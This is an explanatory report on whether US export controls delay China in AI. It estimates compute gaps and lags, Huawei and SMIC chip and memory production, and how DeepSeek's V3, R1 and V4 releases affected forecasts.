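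With g still at 12, Epoch's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China give a lag of about nine and a half months. With ChinaTalk's figure of 14% for China, the lag is about eight months. Both estimates are at the high end of the lags measured in tests of released models, which mostly range from three to eight months. Chinese developers are therefore doing somewhat better than expected from their compute, perhaps because they can learn from American models.

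If the new rule on renting cut Chinese companies off from all the compute that ChinaTalk thinks they use abroad, R would rise from about 5 to 8. The formula then gives a rough estimate of two more months of lag.

### What would happen if the United States sold more chips?

Export controls cause only part of China's lag. American AI companies would probably have more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls, because they have more money. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The delay that controls cause is today's gap minus the gap that would exist without them.

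The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, has estimated how sales would change the gap. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) considered the B30A, a chip Nvidia had planned for China with half the performance of its best model at about half the price. The last column of this table applies the formula with g = 12:

| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage in newly made compute | Lag if the ratio lasted |
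|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 times | 17 months |
| No sales, but China smuggles 4% of US chips | 11–12 times | 12 months |
| Nvidia sells China as large a share as before 2022 | 4 times | 7 months |
| All US chipmakers sell to China on a large scale | China leads by 1.1 times | China two weeks ahead |

Controls with some smuggling would therefore add about five months to the lag, compared with a return to Nvidia's earlier share of sales. If the calculation starts from the present ratio of about seven to one, the difference is closer to three months.

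The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) repeated the exercise for the H200. Without sales or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited sales would cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending on how many chips China wanted and whether American developers used a faster, less precise number format that only Nvidia's newer chips support. If the ratio stayed at 6.7, China would lag by nine months, and if it stayed at 1.2, by one month.

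Older chips could narrow the gap this much because developers can connect more of them. The institute estimated that a Chinese company could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50% more money, and that the Chinese government would probably pay part of the difference.

These scenarios probably overstate how quickly sales would have helped China. They cover only chips made in a single year, but developers also use older chips, so the total gap would change more slowly. The institute also expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s, but Beijing's restrictions helped keep sales at zero for months.

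### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula compares countries, but companies train the models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. The gap between the leading American and Chinese developers could therefore grow even if the two countries' shares stayed the same. If the top American developer had 20 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, for example, the lag would be about 14 months.

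The formula assumes that American and Chinese developers have equally good algorithms, so its estimate of the lag could be too short or too long. If weaker methods double the compute that Chinese developers need, as DeepSeek's founder estimated in 2024, an eightfold compute gap effectively becomes 16-fold and the lag grows by about three months. But if Chinese developers can copy a method that American developers used a lot of compute to discover, the lag is shorter than the formula predicts.

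Compute also helps developers find better algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment reports that OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024, and argues that an advantage in compute compounds because more chips lead to better products, more revenue and more research. If so, a small initial gap could grow every year, and the formula would underestimate the long-run effect of controls.

The same gap means a longer lag if progress slows. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than in 2023. If this slowdown continues and algorithms don't improve faster to make up for it, each chip that China can't get will delay it longer.

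### Do controls speed up China's self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a market without American competition. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia's share of that market has since fallen to zero, Tom's Hardware reported, while Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are starting to train new ones.

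The Institute for Progress replies that Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing domestic ones. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington does. McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

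China's refusal of the H20 supports the institute's view that Beijing will protect its chipmakers anyway. It also suggests that lifting controls would give China less compute than the institute's scenarios assume. Chinese commentators disagree about what to do. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp that wants the best available chips to speed up Chinese AI, even if China keeps depending on the United States.

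Both sides could be right over different periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compute gap would stay at 4 to 1 without controls. With controls, it stays at 8 to 1 until 2032, but Chinese chipmakers then grow strong enough to cut it to 2 to 1. If g = 12, the American lead would be 7 months without controls, compared with 10 months until 2032 and about 3 afterwards with them. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 would then favour controls, while someone who expects it in 2040 might not.

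AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes that the United States sell chips to China but limit their number and quality to preserve its relative advantage. Setting those limits would require reliable figures for China's total compute. ChinaTalk's 90% range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, so officials could easily set the limits too high or too low.

### Forecasts that depend on export policy

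There don't seem to be any published forecasts of how lifting US export controls would change each country's odds of reaching AGI first. The Institute for Progress scenarios come closest, but they predict compute rather than AGI and don't include probabilities for each policy. *Compute Forecast* assumes China's share of compute will rise to about 15% by 2031, which would leave about 69% for the United States. At g = 12, that implies a lag of around seven months, but the forecast doesn't give separate figures for different export policies.

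Even a good pair of conditional forecasts wouldn't directly show what the controls achieve. The US government might tighten them because China was catching up. Forecasters could then give the United States worse odds with tight controls than with loose ones, even if they believed the controls helped.

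## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Huawei, China's largest supplier of AI chips, will probably produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia produces that year. About a third of Huawei's chips will depend on foreign memory, and half will use a slower kind of memory. China is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it also lacks the machines for making the most advanced processors. Neither shortage is likely to end before 2030.

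### From wafer to finished chip

Chipmakers start with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and print many copies of a processor on it. They then cut the wafer into separate pieces, known as dies, and discard the ones that don't work. A packaging company joins one or more working dies to stacks of HBM. The finished packages, which most people simply call chips, go into servers. Whichever part runs out first sets the limit on output:

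packages = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per package),

where yield is the share of dies that work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country processes 10,000 wafers a month, that each wafer has room for 80 dies, and that 40% of the dies work. That gives 320,000 working dies a month. With two dies in each package, that is enough for 1.92 million packages a year. But if each package needs eight memory stacks and the country has only 8 million stacks for the year, output falls to 1 million packages. If each package performs 30% as well as a reference Nvidia chip, the year's output is equivalent in performance to 300,000 of those Nvidia chips.

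Doubling the yield in this example would add nothing, but doubling the memory supply would raise output to 1.92 million. Real factories also ruin some packages during assembly. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of Huawei's earlier chips failed at this stage, and the same failure rate would cut the 1 million packages to 800,000.

### Wafers and yield

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Its best factories use roughly "7-nanometre" technology, a label for a generation of chipmaking in which smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend chips share this capacity with phone processors and with AI chips from companies such as Cambricon,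 though Huawei is also building its own factories.

Large dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²).

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that chipmakers can print, would have a yield of 12%.

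Huawei has probably shrunk its dies for this reason. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². A wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about 14 of the larger dies would work, compared with 50 of the smaller ones, so the smaller design would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon per wafer. Designers can raise these yields by switching off the faulty parts of a die.

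Analysts disagree about whether SMIC makes enough dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to have more than enough by the end of 2025. McGuire was less sure, because the Ascend 950 has less processing power than the 910C. He suspected that SMIC was struggling and that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made most or all of the dies for Huawei's earlier chips, in breach of export controls. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reported that the research firm TechInsights had opened a 910C and found TSMC dies inside. That supports McGuire's suspicion, but a single chip can't show who made the dies in hundreds of thousands of others.

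### Lithography machines

SMIC can't easily make more advanced chips because it can't buy the lithography machines it would need. These machines use light to print circuits on wafers, and the most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep it from selling them to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. Their light has a longer wavelength, so SMIC prints the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and causes more errors.

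According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects both companies to improve at a similar pace, so that TSMC keeps this twofold advantage through 2030.

The controls on DUV machines are weaker. Patel and colleagues reported that in 2025 China could still buy an ASML model capable of making 7-nanometre chips. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies used the delay to stock up on machines. American lawmakers were still asking about the differences between US and allied controls at a hearing in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that controls could slow Huawei and SMIC but not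 stop them.

China is also trying to build its own DUV machines. An unnamed Chinese company reportedly began manufacturing an advanced one in summer 2026, according to Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026). Domestic machines could protect SMIC if the United States and its allies stopped selling DUV machines to China, but they wouldn't close the gap with TSMC.

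An EUV machine could do so, and China has a prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built one that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would take longer. ASML needed more than a decade to get from prototypes to machines that chipmakers used for mass production. Epoch AI doesn't expect usable Chinese machines until after 2030.

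Huawei's other plan, LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, which fits more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. Huawei reports that its first partly stacked phone chip, in 2026, raised density by 54%. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because they run hotter and are less likely to have two working layers. With Epoch's yields, about half of two-layer phone chip stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. Nvidia is likely to start stacking in 2028, using much denser layers.

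### The memory shortage

Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. China's largest memory company, CXMT, is good at making ordinary memory but has only just started on HBM.

CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). They expected this to rise to about 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. They also estimated that only 35% of CXMT's dies for one type of HBM would work, and that 70% of the finished stacks would. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25%. Dies can crack, bend or overheat during stacking, and these problems get worse with taller stacks.

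CXMT also has commercial reasons to avoid HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as much data as a wafer of HBM and, during the current global memory shortage, earns a higher profit. CXMT doesn't mention HBM in its plans for the money from its share sale. But Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push the company towards HBM.

Forecasts of Chinese HBM production have been too optimistic so far. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. By January, technical problems and pressure to use Chinese equipment were delaying production, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late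 November.

Huawei is nevertheless shipping its own brand of HBM without saying who makes it. If the supplier is a Chinese factory, China may be further along than outsiders think. If Huawei is repackaging foreign memory, its supply could run out or depend on smuggling.

### Stockpiles and substitutes

Huawei's recent output relied heavily on parts it obtained before the United States closed the loopholes. The company secured about 3 million dies from TSMC through a Chinese intermediary, enough for chips with the computing power of roughly 1 million Nvidia H100s, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Chinese companies also bought 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung delivered 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks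 are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. Its estimate of where Huawei will get the memory for that year's chips shows how little comes from Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
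| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The 240,000 figure may be too high, since Downing reports that nobody in China was making HBM in volume as of late November. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

The 950PR lets Huawei make more chips than its supply of HBM would otherwise allow, but it moves data half as fast as the 910C. The slower speed matters little when a model reads a user's question, because the chip processes all the words together, but much more when the model writes its answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Two countries with the same number of chips could therefore differ greatly in their ability to run AI agents, which write a lot of text.

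### Forecasts for 2025 to 2028

Forecasts of Chinese chip production differ partly because they count different things. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* covers high-end chips from all Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress converts Huawei's output into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, in an estimate that Feith (2026) gave in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

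| Forecast | Date | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Up to 200,000 | – | – | – | Ascend chips |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – | – | Ascend chips, with only Chinese HBM in 2026 |
| Huawei's reported target | 2025 | – | 600,000 | – | – | Ascend 910C only |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | – | Ascend chips |
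| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | – | Ascend chips |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | – | 2.1 million | – | – | High-end chips from all Chinese companies, over half from Huawei |
| Institute for Progress | June 2026 | – | 62,000–160,000 | – | – | Huawei's output in B300-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | – | Ascend chips |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | – | – | – | Just under 1 million | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents |

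Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, according to data from the market researcher IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is four times the Commerce Department's maximum forecast and almost exactly the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues predicted. It also matches McGuire's high case, which he had described as double the highest public estimates. He seems to have overlooked the 805,000 forecast, because he credited the same research firm, SemiAnalysis, with a forecast of only 200,000 to 300,000.

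These shipments don't show how many chips China could have made alone, since many of the chips contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. Kessler's figure may have been closer to purely Chinese production, but it was a poor predictor of how many chips Chinese developers would get.

Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. If it does, it will have made at least five times as many chips as Patel and colleagues thought possible with Chinese HBM. At least half of the difference would come from the 950PR's slower memory, which they had considered unsuitable for leading language models.

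China looks stronger when measured by the number of chips it makes than by their computing power. Epoch expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but they would have the computing power of only 880,000 H100s, about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei's output lower, at 1–2% of American production, partly because it compares Huawei with the whole United States rather than Nvidia alone.

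Huawei's roadmap gives launch dates and performance but not production volumes. In September 2025 the company planned to release the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. A year later it split the chip into two versions, due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that the training version would arrive three quarters early but that Huawei had admitted it couldn't keep up with demand. An earlier launch won't help much if Huawei can't get the memory the chips need.

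### Large clusters and software

Chinese chips used to be catching up with American ones. Epoch AI found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but that Nvidia's B200 was later only three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. The gap has since widened. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in a low-precision number format often used to run models, and Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

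Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. A newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed to link 8,192.

The larger SuperPoD has a weakness in how its chips communicate. Data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested, whereas every chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Software can reduce the problem by keeping closely related work on neighbouring chips. This may suit mixture-of-experts models, whose parts can be spread across many chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well the system performs.

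Large clusters also can't fix a shortage of chips. Even if Huawei put all 1.5 million of its 2026 chips into SuperPoDs, it could fill only about 183. AsiaOne reported that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers by September 2026, but not how many chips those systems contained.

Software is another reason Chinese chips perform worse in practice than on paper. Developers who use Nvidia chips rely on the company's mature programming system, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Huawei said in September that its AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers. McGuire cites a DeepSeek finding that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100.

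The software for Chinese chips may improve faster than the hardware. Export controls encourage Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, and their engineers then find faults that Huawei can fix. Meituan says it trained a large model entirely on Chinese chips, which suggests that at least some developers can already do this. But Epoch AI thinks the process is at an early stage.

### What this means for who reaches AGI first

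If AGI arrives before 2030, Chinese chips are unlikely to be the reason China gets there first. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei kept its 2026 share, the figure would be about 4%. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese factories, the figure would rise to 11%, but Epoch considers that implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

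Estimates for the years after 2035 are much less certain. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch has Huawei producing the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s, or about 12–18% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. There don't seem to be any detailed forecasts beyond that, so the shares for 2035 in this table are invented. The lags use the earlier formula for turning a compute gap into months, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year:

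| Chinese output | Share of Nvidia's, 2028 | Lag | Invented share, 2035 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 22 months | 5% | 14 months |
| Middle | 4% | 16 months | 20% | 8 months |
| High | 11% | 11 months | 100% | None |

These lags would apply if Chinese developers used only Huawei's chips and American developers used only Nvidia's. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese-made chips provide only about a third of China's compute, so its actual lag is shorter. Imports could also matter more than Huawei's production in the next few years. McGuire calculated that 3 million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own chip production could in any single year until at least 2028 or 2029.

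Before 2030, the United States is the favourite at all three levels of Chinese output. Higher output would mainly help China stay close enough to benefit from an American mistake or a better Chinese method. After 2035, the United States would still be the favourite if Chinese output were low. At the middle level, China's lag would be short enough for better algorithms to overcome, and at the high level the United States would have no advantage in compute.

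China could reach the high level only if it mass-produced HBM and either built working EUV machines or learned to stack large processors reliably. Even if the first stacked Ascend chips arrive on time in 2030, Huawei will need several more years to make enough of them to fill large data centres.

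## How did DeepSeek's releases change the forecasts?

Estimates of the American lead fell from years to months around the time DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, though some of the drop came before R1. Nobody can measure whether the releases made forecasters more likely to expect China to reach AGI first, because no public forecast on that question seems to survive from both before and after. DeepSeek's later models have stayed several months behind the best American ones, which suggests that DeepSeek was following a cost trend American companies shared, and that export controls slowed DeepSeek without stopping it.

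### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3, a general language model, came close to the best American models on some tasks. R1 is V3 with extra training in reasoning, and it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier.

V3 was cheap to train mainly because it is a mixture-of-experts model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The rule of thumb for training compute counts only the parameters in use, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens took about

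6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs to run. A language model normally stores a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. In a long conversation, these numbers can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 uses a method called latent attention to store them in compressed form.

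R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program compares the answers with the correct one or runs the code the model wrote. Suppose the model solves a maths problem in two of eight attempts. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the two attempts that beat the average and less likely to repeat the other six.

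DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, using no examples of human reasoning, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company began with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers.

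### What the $5.6 million paid for

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, and the main stage of training took less than two months.

The figure covers one successful training run. Bank of America called it "misleading" because it leaves out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. It also leaves out the cost of buying chips. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, which Amodei valued at around $1 billion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. At that price, about $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million.

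Many comparisons with American models were therefore misleading. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares V3's cost of $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered a better model than V3. If his figure is right, DeepSeek's training run was several times cheaper than Anthropic's, but nowhere near a hundred times cheaper.

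### Forecasts before and after R1

Forecasters had underestimated how soon a Chinese model would rank highly on a public leaderboard. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by a Chinese organization* (2024), 88 people gave a 30% chance that a Chinese model would enter the top three on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The question opened in October 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025. If the forecasters thought every month equally likely, their forecast implied about a 9% chance of this happening so early.

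Some forecasters had expected China to do well. Metaculus users gave an 83% chance of "yes" on *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), and the question resolved "yes" in May 2024, seven months before V3. By contrast, *China-AI forecasts*, written no later than May 2024, called it very unlikely that China could seriously challenge American AI companies without political reform.

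Expert estimates of the American lead also fell, though Eric Schmidt had already lowered his from years to zero before R1 came out. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, estimated in May that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, but thought China was unlikely to gain a lasting lead.

There is much less evidence about who would be first. Traders in Manifold's market on the first publicly available AGI gave a Chinese company a 34% chance in both November and mid-December 2024, but no later figure seems to survive. In April 2025, traders in Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* gave "a Chinese company" 3%, compared with 87% for the named American companies. They could have given China even less before R1, but after its release they clearly didn't expect China to take the lead soon.

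| Question | Before R1 | After R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Chinese company build the first public AGI? (Manifold) | 34% | No archived figure | Can't be measured |
| Will a Chinese company lead at the end of 2025? (Manifold) | No archived figure | 3% | Can't be measured |
| Who will develop the first AGI? (Metaculus) | Not yet open | At most 26% for China | Can't be measured |
| How far behind is China? (individual experts) | From two or three years to none | Three to six months | Mostly shorter |
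| When will AGI arrive? (Amodei) | 2026–27 | 2026–27 | None |

AGI dates are just as hard to compare, because there seems to be no archived Metaculus median from shortly before R1. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases hadn't changed his date. Even if the Metaculus date moved that winter, DeepSeek might not have been the cause, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had written two weeks before R1 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

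The stock market reacted far more strongly than the forecasters did. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, erasing roughly $600 billion of its value, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). Investors seem to have feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, so the fall is not evidence of which country they expected to build AGI first. They were also slow to react, since DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million training cost a month earlier.

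Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". He argued that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend as much as before and get a better model, because a better model is worth so much to them.

### Three explanations for DeepSeek's success

Critics of export controls saw DeepSeek as proof that the policy had failed. The United States had tried to keep China away from the frontier, but a Chinese company had come close to it using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules.

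Others replied that the export controls hadn't had time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Amodei thought DeepSeek had bought many of its chips while they were still legal, and had perhaps a third to half as many as a major American developer. He expected that gap to "grow greatly" with the next generation of chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had similarly said in a July 2024 interview that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. He said this before V3 made DeepSeek famous, so he wasn't making excuses for a disappointing model.

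Amodei's main argument was that V3's low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had developed the models he compared V3 with roughly a year earlier, and he judged V3 to be worse by an amount equivalent to a twofold difference in cost. Multiplying the two gives

4 × 2 = 8,

so a cost eight times lower would have been "on trend". If the American model had cost $40 million (an assumed figure), the trend would predict $5 million for V3.

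This estimate is rough because Amodei guessed the fourfold rate, chose the factor of two himself and didn't reveal what Claude had cost. He was already campaigning for stricter controls, too. But *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers some independent support. It uses standard scaling formulas to predict that a model like V3 would take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3's cost was therefore about what you would expect from its design, although the formulas can't show whether other companies could have matched its quality at that price.

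Amodei may have underrated R1. He called it much less interesting than V3 because it essentially reproduced o1. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that he had ignored R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered more important than R1. OpenAI had kept its method secret, so R1-Zero gave outsiders their first clear evidence that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning like o1's without human examples.

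The three explanations imply different paths for DeepSeek's later models. If the export controls had failed, DeepSeek should have caught up with the US labs. If the controls needed more time to work, it should have fallen further behind. If DeepSeek was following the trend of falling costs, the gap should have stayed about the same, provided its chip supply kept pace.

### V4 and the models since

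DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026 in a large version called Pro and a small one called Flash.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Used per token | Chips used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Nvidia H800 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Undisclosed, probably Nvidia Blackwell |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | Probably Nvidia Blackwell, with some Huawei Ascend |
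| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | Undisclosed |
| V5 | Not yet released | Unknown | Unknown | Huawei Ascend 950, reportedly |

DeepSeek kept reducing the compute and memory its models need. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when V4-Pro works with a million-token text, it needs 27% as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the preceding text. V4.1-Flash uses about 890 bytes of this memory per token, so a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte.

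DeepSeek remained behind the frontier despite these savings. The company estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind, while CAISI put the model eight months behind overall. Amodei had described V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. The estimates use different methods, but they show no sign that DeepSeek closed the gap or fell much further behind in the 16 months between V3 and V4.

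Traders on prediction markets didn't see V4 as another advance on the scale of R1. Orrery's *Will DeepSeek have a #1 AI model by June 30?* (2026) shows the price of "yes" on Polymarket falling from about 7% to 2% in the week of the release, though trades worth a few thousand dollars could have caused the drop.

V4's price and size reflected the shortage of chips. Baptista reported for Reuters that DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3 used. At the growth rate that Stanford HAI reported, the world's AI compute would have grown almost fivefold over the same period. DeepSeek may have chosen to train a smaller model, but Shan and Patel still concluded in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026) that the company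 "cannot buy the compute it needs".

However, DeepSeek did obtain some restricted chips. A model's weights start out as random numbers, and different chips generate them in slightly different patterns that can still be detected after training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found that the patterns in both versions of V4 match those of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

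Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, assuming DeepSeek also used them for the training itself. Nobody can tell from the weights where the chips were. DeepSeek could have smuggled them into China, or it could have used them in a data centre abroad, which US rules generally allowed at the time.

The Blackwell chips make it harder to judge the controls. Amodei had expected DeepSeek to fall further behind, and the chips may explain why it didn't. But a few thousand chips are far fewer than the millions he thought AGI would require, and he never claimed that controls could stop small-scale smuggling. V4 therefore fits the cost-trend explanation best, since DeepSeek improved about as fast as its American rivals while its chip supply was limited but not cut off.

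### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

The case that export controls had failed would be much stronger if DeepSeek could train a leading model on Chinese chips. TechInsights' *DeepSeek V4* (2026) came close to saying they had failed, describing V4 as running on Huawei chips "that weren't supposed to work". But running a finished model is easier than training one, so it is weaker evidence that the controls failed.

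DeepSeek has made progress in running its models on Huawei's chips. It gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to V4. In December 2026 it published the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other Chinese companies can now use this software instead of solving the same problems themselves.

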